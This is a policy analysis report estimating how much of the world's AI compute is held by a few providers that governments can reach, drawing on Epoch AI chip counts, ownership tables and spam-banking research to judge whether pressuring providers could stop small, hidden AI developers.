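# How much AI compute runs through a few controllable providers, and whether that gives lasting leverage

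## What is being measured, and why would it give anyone leverage?

AI compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, mostly in large data centres, and a developer who doesn't own such chips has to rent them. Governments might therefore be able to stop a dangerous AI project by putting pressure on the companies that sell or rent out the chips, instead of on the developer. This report calls this approach facilitator pressure.

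Suppose a dozen engineers, spread over several countries, have some money but no data centre. They want 1,000 AI chips for a month to train a model that a government thinks is dangerous. The government can't easily arrest them and may not know their names, so it asks every provider it can reach to turn them down. The engineers might still train the model if a provider in another country has 1,000 chips to spare, if they find a way to manage with 50, or if they sign up undetected as a firm that sells weather forecasts.

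A small, scattered or hidden group like this is a diffuse developer. A controllable provider is an owner or seller of compute that a given government can identify and can compel or persuade to refuse a customer. Which providers count therefore depends on the government. For example, the Chinese government can give orders to a cloud company in Shenzhen, but the US government mostly can't.

### Chips, operations and models

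The relevant chips are accelerators, which are built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. An accelerator's work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and its speed in FLOP per second.

Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a data-centre chip from 2022) that would have the same computing speed. The conversion ignores memory and the speed of the links between chips, so two stocks of equal size in H100-equivalents can differ in what they can train. A stock of gaming cards, for example, will usually do worse than the equivalent number of H100s.

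Training sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by passing huge amounts of text or other data through the model and correcting its errors. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Running a model, or inference, means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run or modify them, so a group that starts with such a model avoids the cost of the original training.

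For a dense language model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a simple rule gives the size of that bill:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per parameter for each token. Passing a token forward through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much, or another 4. The rule leaves out some smaller terms. For models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count.

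A model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can in principle do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, but it spends much of its time waiting for data and for other chips, so 4 × 10^14 is a reasonable working figure. At that rate the run takes about 694,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for 29 days. This is roughly the model that the engineers in the example could train. If they got only 3 × 10^14 operations a second from each chip, they would need nearly 39 days.

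Fine-tuning follows the same rule but uses far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 24,000 times less than the original training.

The companies that rent out accelerators include hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and neoclouds (newer firms, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators).

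### Why compute looks governable

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and rates it high on four properties: a government can detect it, exclude people from it and count it, and only a few firms produce it.

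Facilitator pressure depends mostly on excludability. Anyone who wants to use an accelerator must possess it or rent it from someone who does, and the possessor can always cut the network connection or the power. While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can. Once somebody has published data or an algorithm, however, copies cost almost nothing and no one can recall them. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. They also note that most AI development runs on rented chips, and that outside China a few cloud companies held most of the data centres able to train large models.

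Detectability is a weaker source of leverage than it first appears. Sastry and colleagues have in mind clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators that draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. They estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At the same rate, 1,000 chips would draw about 1.3 megawatts, which is much easier to miss among other industrial loads. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its customers are computing, so the government needs the owner to check and report it.

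Compute is easier to measure than engineering talent because chips are physical objects that can be counted and have published speeds.

TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and in early 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. This concentration gives governments leverage over new chips. It gives them very little over chips already installed, because the owner decides who uses those, unless manufacturers build in some form of remote control, which Sastry and colleagues list among the ideas worth exploring.

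They acknowledge that the argument has limits, because algorithms and chips improve, some narrow models may be dangerous while needing little compute, and controls give people a reason to evade them. Running one copy of a model also takes far less hardware than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips. They recommend that regulators leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. So their case is strongest for industrial projects, and the engineers with 1,000 chips are somewhere near the smallest scale it covers.

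### When a concentrated industry becomes a chokepoint

A government can't necessarily use an industry for leverage just because a few firms dominate it. In *Weaponised interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the other conditions for networks with hubs, which are points through which much of the traffic has to pass. A state has a "chokepoint effect" when it can limit or penalise other people's use of a hub. This requires physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that allow the state to give the order. If the hubs lie in several countries, those countries have to agree.

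Farrell and Newman's two main cases differ in whether the United States could shut others out. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, served about 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries by 2016, and the United States and its allies together could make it cut off a country's banks. The internet's hubs were in the United States, which drew enormous amounts of intelligence from them. But it had no institutions for making its internet companies shut others out, and successive administrations preferred an open network. Farrell and Newman add that the approach cannot work in the oil market, which has too many sellers to offer a single point of control.

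Rented compute seems to fall between SWIFT and oil. A bank joins SWIFT because other banks are on it, so a rival service is worth little until thousands of banks move together. Compute is more like oil in that an hour on an H100 is worth about the same whoever sells it, and a customer can switch clouds without waiting for others to do the same. The cost of data centres and the scarcity of chips keep the number of sellers down, and either could ease.

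Targets also respond. When the United States cut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of its supply chains, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman expected similar reactions wherever states pressed their advantage. Farrell has since written in *The Weaponized World Economy* about other powers that have their own chokepoints.

### A measured precedent: the spammers' banks

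The SWIFT example concerns states and large banks. The best measurements of pressure on small, hidden actors come from research on email spam. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced how spam turns into money, looking for the stage at which spammers had the fewest alternatives.

The researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the domains behind 98% of them, and picked out the sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. They traced some 69,000 domain names to only 45 affiliate programmes, sales organisations that pay spammers a commission. They then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 reached authorisation. An arrangement with their card issuer let them see which bank had taken the money on the merchant's side.

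Only 13 banks appeared, and three of them served over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. One of the three, Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, served over 60%. These are shares of spam volume, not of money paid. They also depend on the assumption that each programme used the same bank for all its sites, which held in the test purchases with only two exceptions.

Domain registration and web hosting were also concentrated. A single Russian registrar had handled almost 40% of the domains, and 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80% of the spam. Web hosting was nearly as concentrated as banking, but banks were the better target because spammers could replace a lost host or domain much faster than a lost merchant account. A new domain cost a dollar or less, and hijacked computers that could relay a website cost between $5 and $200 per thousand. A new merchant account took days or weeks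 of checks, few banks would knowingly accept such customers, and payment firms withheld part of the takings as security. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for four months after the study. Many programmes had changed banks by then, but only one bank was new to the list.

Pressing the banks was still a proposal at that stage, but brand owners soon began filing complaints with the card networks, which could fine the banks concerned. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results by following 40 programmes for two years and making 429 purchases. Of 48 merchant accounts that drew complaints and then went out of use, 33 were replaced by an account at a different bank and 5 by another account at the same bank. The researchers found no working replacement for the other 10. Of 185 accounts that went out of use without a complaint, 34 had no successor, which is nearly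 the same proportion. Overall, the figures show more sellers moving than closing, although each move could cost them weeks of sales and the money their old bank was holding.

In counterfeit software, by contrast, one large software maker pursued every programme and every new account that a programme opened. Six of 16 accounts were never replaced. That is a small sample, but forum posts support this, including one on a Russian-language forum that said all the programmes had closed. The medicine sellers, a bigger and richer trade that faced less thorough complaints, mostly found another bank. They also began disguising what they sold. In 2010 close to 90% of their transactions carried the correct category code for pharmaceuticals, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one.

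So persistence mattered a lot, as did the scarcity of willing banks. It is less clear how far this applies to compute. A spammer needs a bank every day, so each interruption costs him money, and the authorities don't have to succeed every time. A developer needs 1,000 chips for a month and then has the model permanently, so only one provider has to agree, once. Investigators could also identify a spammer's bank by ordering some pills, but they have no comparable way to find out where a hidden group is training.

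### The four quantities

Leverage over a diffuse developer depends on what share of compute the controllable providers hold, how much capacity exists outside them, how much compute the developer needs, and how well the providers can identify the right customer.

The controlled share is the fraction of accelerator capacity that controllable providers hold. It can be badly misleading on its own, though it is the natural figure to report first. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has 10 million H100-equivalents and controllable providers hold 95% of them. The other 5% is still 500,000, which is 500 times what the engineers in the example want.

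They could not use all of that. Much of it will be already in use, scattered in small lots, or held by owners who would refuse them. Outside capacity means the part a developer could use without any controllable provider, and it is much harder to estimate than the share.

Whether it is enough depends on required compute, which is the FLOP needed to reach a given capability at a given date by a given route. The date matters because of algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a training run yields per FLOP, apart from improvements in chips. As efficiency rises, the same capability needs a smaller run. The route matters because fine-tuning an open-weight model can take thousands of times less compute than training a new one. If required compute falls, pressure on providers might therefore weaken even if the controlled share stays the same.

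Even a complete monopoly would give a provider no leverage if it couldn't tell whom to refuse. Spam-era merchants had help hiding their identities. McCoy, quoted in Global Security Mag's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, described intermediaries skilled at setting up shell companies and bank accounts for sellers of counterfeit goods. A developer could presumably hire similar help to rent chips. Providers can ask every customer for more proof of identity, but that drives away honest customers too. One medicine-selling programme began demanding photo identification from new customers to screen out undercover buyers. According to McCoy and colleagues, an affiliate then complained that only about a tenth of orders were going through.

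## How are the world's AI chips counted?

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips. Chip companies rarely publish how many they sell, and most owners don't say how many they have, so analysts estimate the number from evidence such as sales revenue, factory capacity, construction budgets, electricity supply and satellite images of data centres. One of the fullest public counts is *AI Chip Sales*, a database run by the research institute Epoch AI. It covers the main AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon.

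### Revenue divided by price

Most of the count comes from company accounts. Suppose a chip company reports $50 billion of data-centre revenue in a quarter, 80% of it from accelerators that sell for an average of $30,000 each. Then the company sold $40 billion / $30,000 = 1.33 million accelerators. The estimate falls to 1.07 million if the average price was 25% higher and rises to 1.78 million if it was 25% lower. Large buyers negotiate in private, so the price is usually the least certain number in the calculation.

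The estimate also depends on the mix of chips. Suppose $6 billion of the $40 billion came from H20s, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules, at $12,000 each. That is 500,000 H20s. The other $34 billion buys 1.13 million of the more expensive chips, so the total rises to 1.63 million. But an H20 has about 15% of an H100's computing speed. If the more expensive chips are H100s, the total in H100-equivalents falls from 1.33 million to 1.21 million.

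Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate the number of chips Nvidia sells from its revenue. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates "compute" from networking equipment. Compute has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years. Because compute revenue includes a little software and cloud income, Epoch AI treats 95–99% of it as hardware. It then splits the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by a range of prices from press reports and analysts. The range is $22,000 to $30,000 for H100s and H200s sold in 2025, and $33,000 to $42,000 for the GB200, a chip from the next generation (Blackwell). Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, which inflates the revenue per chip by an uncertain amount.

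In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million Blackwells outside China. These figures provide a check on Epoch AI's model, which gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million, making its Blackwell estimate about 15% too low. The Hopper estimate was closer, but that is limited evidence of the model's accuracy. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug had pushed the Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure, and the modellers then raised their price assumptions slightly to bring it back down.

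Google's TPUs are harder to count because they had no market price until recently, when Google only used them itself or rented them out. Google buys them from Broadcom, which helps design them and arranges their manufacture. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that custom accelerators made up 65–70% of that, or about $8–8.5 billion. Meta, the other main customer, spent about $1 billion, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Epoch AI estimates a TPU's price by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then allowing for Broadcom's profit margin, which is probably about 60%. At that margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

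Each of these steps can go wrong. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about when Broadcom switched from one TPU generation to the next, and about Broadcom's margins. The changes raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimated computing power by 36%.

Epoch AI has no comparable revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' estimates. For 2025, these range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department, which may have counted only chips made entirely in China) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm).

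### Packaging and memory

An accelerator's processor sits beside stacks of very fast memory, and a factory has to join them into one package. TSMC packages most leading accelerators, using a process called CoWoS. Few plants can do this work, so their capacity limits how many accelerators anyone can make.

Suppose, again for illustration, that TSMC packages 20,000 wafers a month for one customer and that each wafer yields 16 working accelerators. The customer then gets at most 320,000 accelerators a month, or 3.84 million a year. The supply of memory stacks, divided by the number each accelerator needs, gives a second limit, and the lower of the two applies. TSMC doesn't publish how it divides its capacity among customers, so the number of wafers for each customer is hard to find out.

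Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a dataset on how much of the world's advanced chip-making, memory and packaging capacity the leading chip designers use. These figures are calculated from the sales estimates, so they are not an independent count of chips, and errors in the estimates carry over to them, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The dataset is still a useful check, because the sales estimates must be wrong if they require more packaging than TSMC could supply. Its annual figures agree with those of several outside analysts, including JP Morgan and TrendForce.

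### Spending and electricity

Cloud companies publish their capital spending, but that figure also includes land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers. Even an exact figure for chip spending would not show how many H100-equivalents it bought, because computing speed per dollar differs between chips. Epoch AI calculates that at the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought almost six times as much computing speed as a dollar spent on an H100 or H200, and a dollar spent on Amazon's Trainium2 bought more than four times as much. At $25,000 per H100, $10 billion could therefore mean 400,000 H100-equivalents or more than 2 million, depending on the buyer.

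Spending is a better guide to growth. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hyperscalers have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, while AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the computing power added each year grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2. That is reasonably close to the 2.7 estimated from chip sales for 2025, and the gap could mean that chips took a larger share of the budgets.

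A company's chips can be estimated more directly if it discloses its power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a data centre needs roughly 1,400 watts for each one, because it also has to power cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 1.9 gigawatts would support about 1.36 million H100s. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at 1,200 watts but is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so if OpenAI had only B200s, the same power would support the computing capacity of about 2 million H100s.

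Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains how to choose between such figures. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips and rents them on long contracts, so the chips it adds each year should resemble what Nvidia sold that year. This assumption gives an estimate of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.

OpenAI's spending provides a check on the power-based estimate of its fleet. Its cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly $16 billion. At an assumed $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent, that would pay for about 910,000 running all year. That average is plausible if the fleet grew from 400,000 to 1.7 million over the year, as the power-based estimate suggests. Epoch AI also found that the two methods gave broadly similar answers.

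### Lists of known clusters

To know whom to contact, a government needs a list of who has which chips and where, which totals don't provide. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled such a list in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, covering 501 leading systems from 2019 to 2025 and another 225 from earlier years. They looked for systems through automated Google searches and existing compilations, then searched by hand for each system's chips, starting date, performance, owner and location. Their main sources were company announcements, Epoch AI's dataset of notable AI models, and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers to which operators submit their own results.

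The list is estimated to cover about 10% of the total performance of all AI chips produced until 2025, and about 15% of the largest companies' chip stocks. But it includes about half of the systems used in the 25 largest training runs.

Systems mostly get onto the list because somebody publicised them, so it favours national laboratories and companies that want to advertise their size and misses owners who prefer to keep quiet. The missing systems probably have a different mix of owners, so multiplying everything on the list by ten would give a distorted picture of the world. The entry threshold also rises with the performance of the leading system, so a cluster that qualified in 2020 could be far too small by 2025. Clusters of 1,000 chips, all that the engineers in the earlier example need, are among the most likely to be missing.

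For the biggest sites, analysts can also use building permits and satellite images. The buildings and cooling equipment visible in an image help them estimate how much power a site can use, and therefore how many chips it can hold.

Amazon's Trainium2 chip offers a check on how reliable these counts are, because its total has been estimated by several methods. Epoch AI used satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that two campuses built for the AI company Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1 million Trainium2s at the end of 2025. To estimate the world total, it had to guess what share of Anthropic's Trainium2s were at these campuses (70–85%) and what share of all Trainium2s Anthropic used (60–90%). One model built this way gave 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Epoch AI's first published figure was 2.5 million.

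In February 2026, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million Trainium2s. A year earlier, the bank Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million for 2025 alone, which fits well with 1.4 million for 2024 and 2025 together. The packaging method therefore came closer than the 1.9 million estimate based on satellite images. The satellite-based figure for the two campuses may still have been right. If they did hold 1 million chips, they had nearly three quarters of all Trainium2s, whereas the 1.9 million estimate implied only a little over half. Most of the error would then have come from guessing how many chips were elsewhere.

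The mistake had little effect on the world total. A Trainium2 has about two thirds of an H100's computing speed, so overcounting by 1.1 million chips added about 740,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of the stock.

Another approach uses customs records. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a dataset, listed on its *AI chips* page, that combines these records with domestic production figures to estimate which countries the chips end up in.

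### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Epoch AI converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in eight binary digits. Halving the number of digits makes arithmetic less precise but roughly doubles the speed of most chips, so the choice of format usually makes little difference to the comparison. Google's TPU v4 is an exception because it is no faster at 8 bits than at 16. It counts as 0.14 of an H100 at 8 bits but would count as 0.28 at 16 bits, a format that developers also use for training.

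Memory makes a bigger difference. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and an H100 has 80, yet each counts as one H100-equivalent. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so its speed at running a model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic. The H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, but it has more memory, reads it faster, and can rival an H100 at some kinds of inference. A stock of H20s is therefore worth much more for running models than its size in H100-equivalents suggests, and rather less for training them.

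*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. By this index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew only 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The standard unit therefore understates how quickly the capacity to run models is growing.

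For training, the connections between chips matter too. A thousand H100s scattered across many cities in servers of eight can spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, yet they add as much to a chip count as a thousand in one building with fast connections.

### From chips sold to chips at work

By Epoch AI's estimate, companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Not all of these were running:

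working stock = chips sold − chips awaiting installation − chips broken or retired

The estimate of how many chips are in operation depends most on the delay between sale and use. A three-month delay implies that about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, and a six-month delay implies about 12 million. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was down to weeks. But a chipmaker may record a sale when it ships to a server manufacturer, some time before any cloud company receives the chips, so a three-month delay between sale and use seems more reasonable than the installation time alone would suggest.

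Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its count, although chips usually last three to six years. This makes little difference because the stock is growing so fast. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 data, Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, in 2022 and 2023. If the owners had scrapped all of them, the stock would be only 280,000 H100-equivalents smaller, or 1.4%. If we start from 16 million and assume for illustration that another 5% of installed chips are out of order, the working stock would be about 15 million.

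Old chips still matter when the customer is a small group, since those A100s come to 280 times what the engineers want.

The stock roughly tripled during 2025, from about 7 million H100-equivalents to 20 million. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) gives a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The older figure is higher largely because it includes 2023, when the factor was roughly 6. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the end of its July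 quarter.

A rough projection from these figures puts the total ever sold at a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Companies bought about 13 million in 2025, and they will add about 33 million in 2026 if they buy 2.5 times as many. The only published third-quarter figure for a large supplier is consistent with this projection. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in that quarter, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or half of what all chip companies together sold in the last quarter of 2025.

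The figure of 20 million chips sold is probably right to within about 25%, though this range is a judgement and not a calculated interval. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for a single type of chip in a single quarter are wider, mostly running from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. But some of these errors cancel out when the figures are added together, and Nvidia, which accounts for more than 60% of the computing power, is the best-documented company because of its disclosures. The number of sold chips that were running is at least as uncertain as the total.

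The count also leaves out gaming cards and some lower-grade data-centre chips, such as Nvidia's L40. These would probably add little to the capacity for very large training runs, but they are the chips a small group could most easily buy.

This is accurate enough to judge how large a company's holdings are relative to the world's, but far too rough to find the capacity held outside known companies by subtracting their holdings from the total. A 10% error is 2 million H100-equivalents, three times Epoch AI's central estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. To learn whether a group could get 1,000 chips, a government would have to look at the possible sellers.

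## How much capacity do the largest companies hold, and which governments can reach them?

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These are the latest figures by owner, and the world total has probably more than doubled since.

### Who owns the chips

The table gives each owner's holdings at the end of 2025 in H100-equivalents, and its share of the 20 million that companies had sold by then. Google's figure comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reported Epoch AI's figures for the other four hyperscalers. Epoch AI estimated the holdings of CoreWeave and xAI (an AI company that has since merged with SpaceX) mainly from the capacity of their data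 centres.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.3% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4.3% | 18 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 2.8% | 8 |
| All Chinese companies | 1.0 | 5% | 0–25 |
| Everyone else | 3.35 | 16.8% | 0–70 |

The last row is a remainder, so it is much less certain than the others. It probably consists mostly of neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 US and European neoclouds combined. The row also includes Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, and many of the projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". National governments promote these projects, but companies usually own them. Sovereign AI projects brought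 in 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK.

Epoch AI groups all Chinese companies in one row, so there are no comparable figures for Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. The row leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

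Google's total depends heavily on its TPUs, which come to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. For most of the other hyperscalers, the main difficulty is estimating each company's share of Nvidia's sales. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but doesn't disclose how much each one spends. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025, Meta for 9.3%, Amazon for 7.5% and Google's parent company for 5.6%.

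Epoch AI starts from estimates like these and compares them with capital spending. For example, if Meta had still accounted for only 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Nvidia's products would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It also allows for discounts that let hyperscalers pay perhaps 5–10% less per server than other buyers, so each of their dollars buys 3–6% more chips than the average dollar.

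CoreWeave is better documented because it discloses its electrical capacity every quarter. It had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that it had 781,000 H100-equivalents running and about 71,000 more waiting for power. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

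If Epoch AI has overestimated Nvidia's total sales, it has also overestimated the holdings of all of Nvidia's customers, but this error distorts their shares less than their chip counts. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, but there are far fewer of these than of Google's or Amazon's own chips.

### How concentrated is that?

The four largest owners have 66% of the total, and the five largest have 71%. An Epoch AI newsletter put the share of the same five companies at about two-thirds, so these figures are probably accurate to within about five points.

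A combined share doesn't show how evenly the companies divide it. Economists often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. The seven companies named in the table contribute 1,265. The other owners add at most about 95, even if a single owner holds the whole Chinese row, provided that none of the rest is bigger than CoreWeave. The index is therefore between about 1,265 and 1,360, roughly the same as for a market of seven or eight equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

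Chip design is far more concentrated. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five companies it covers. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. These shares give an HHI of about 4,800.

The HHI was designed to help judge whether firms can raise prices, and it is a poor guide to whether a small group can find a willing seller. If four firms shared the 3.35 million H100-equivalents in the last row equally, they would add about 70 points to the index. If 3,350 owners had 1,000 each, they would add less than a tenth of a point. The index would be only about 5% lower in the second case, but a government would have to persuade thousands of owners instead of four.

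### Owners, operators, hosts and tenants

Four companies can be involved with the same chip. The owner bought it, the operator runs the servers and decides which accounts can use them, the host provides the building and power, and the tenant rents the computing time.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, held about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Epoch AI reports that the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips and rents them to OpenAI, which has no stake in the campus. A government could go to any of these companies, but what it could get done would depend on the company's role. A host can cut the power to a building, which would stop every customer inside, while an operator can close one account and leave the others running.

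These overlapping roles make it easy to count chips twice. Suppose the world has 150 units of compute. Firm A owns 60 units and rents another 20 from firm B, which owns 30. Adding the 80 units A uses to the 30 B owns gives 110, or 73% of the world's compute, but this counts the 20 rented units twice. The two firms own only 90 units, or 60%.

The same mistake with real figures gives an impossible result. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

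| Developer | Millions of H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The AI laboratories together used about 6.1 million AI chips, and the five hyperscalers owned about 14.25 million. These figures overlap because OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none of the chips they used, and the laboratories at Google and Meta mostly used their parent companies' chips. Adding the figures therefore counts many chips twice and gives 20.4 million, more than all the AI chips that companies had ever sold.

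CoreWeave's customers include OpenAI, Meta and, since April 2026, Anthropic, and all three also get compute elsewhere. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out again, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If an AI company is the final customer, an analyst could mistakenly count the same chip in the neocloud's fleet, in Microsoft's cloud and in the AI company's compute.

Adding up companies' spending can also count the same chips twice. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Much of this is rent. When Anthropic rents a chip that Amazon bought, Amazon's capital spending already includes the cost of that chip.

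Companies can also change roles quickly. SpaceX used to keep nearly all its AI chips for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Anthropic is becoming an owner of chips too. It has ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom, whose chief executive has spoken of supplying 1 gigawatt in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this would be about 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, they would provide 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

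### Why cloud revenue is a poor guide

Competition authorities and market trackers usually measure cloud companies by revenue, which includes services such as storage, databases and web hosting that need few or no AI chips. A company can therefore have a large share of cloud revenue but a much smaller share of AI chips.

Cloud revenue can also understate how much compute a company holds. Meta has no cloud division and so earns no cloud revenue, yet it owns about 11% of the world's AI compute. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes its own Gemini models for business customers. The other half earns no cloud revenue. Resale distorts the figures further, because when Microsoft resells a neocloud's capacity, both companies record revenue from the same chip.

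The controlled share is also less informative because it includes chips that companies keep for themselves. Meta's 2.25 million H100-equivalents add 11 percentage points to the share that the US government could reach. But a small group couldn't have rented those chips anyway, so the government gains nothing by asking Meta to turn the group away.

### Who can give orders to whom

A government normally has authority over whatever is on its territory. Many governments also claim authority over their own companies' conduct abroad, so a data centre in one country can also be subject to another country's laws.

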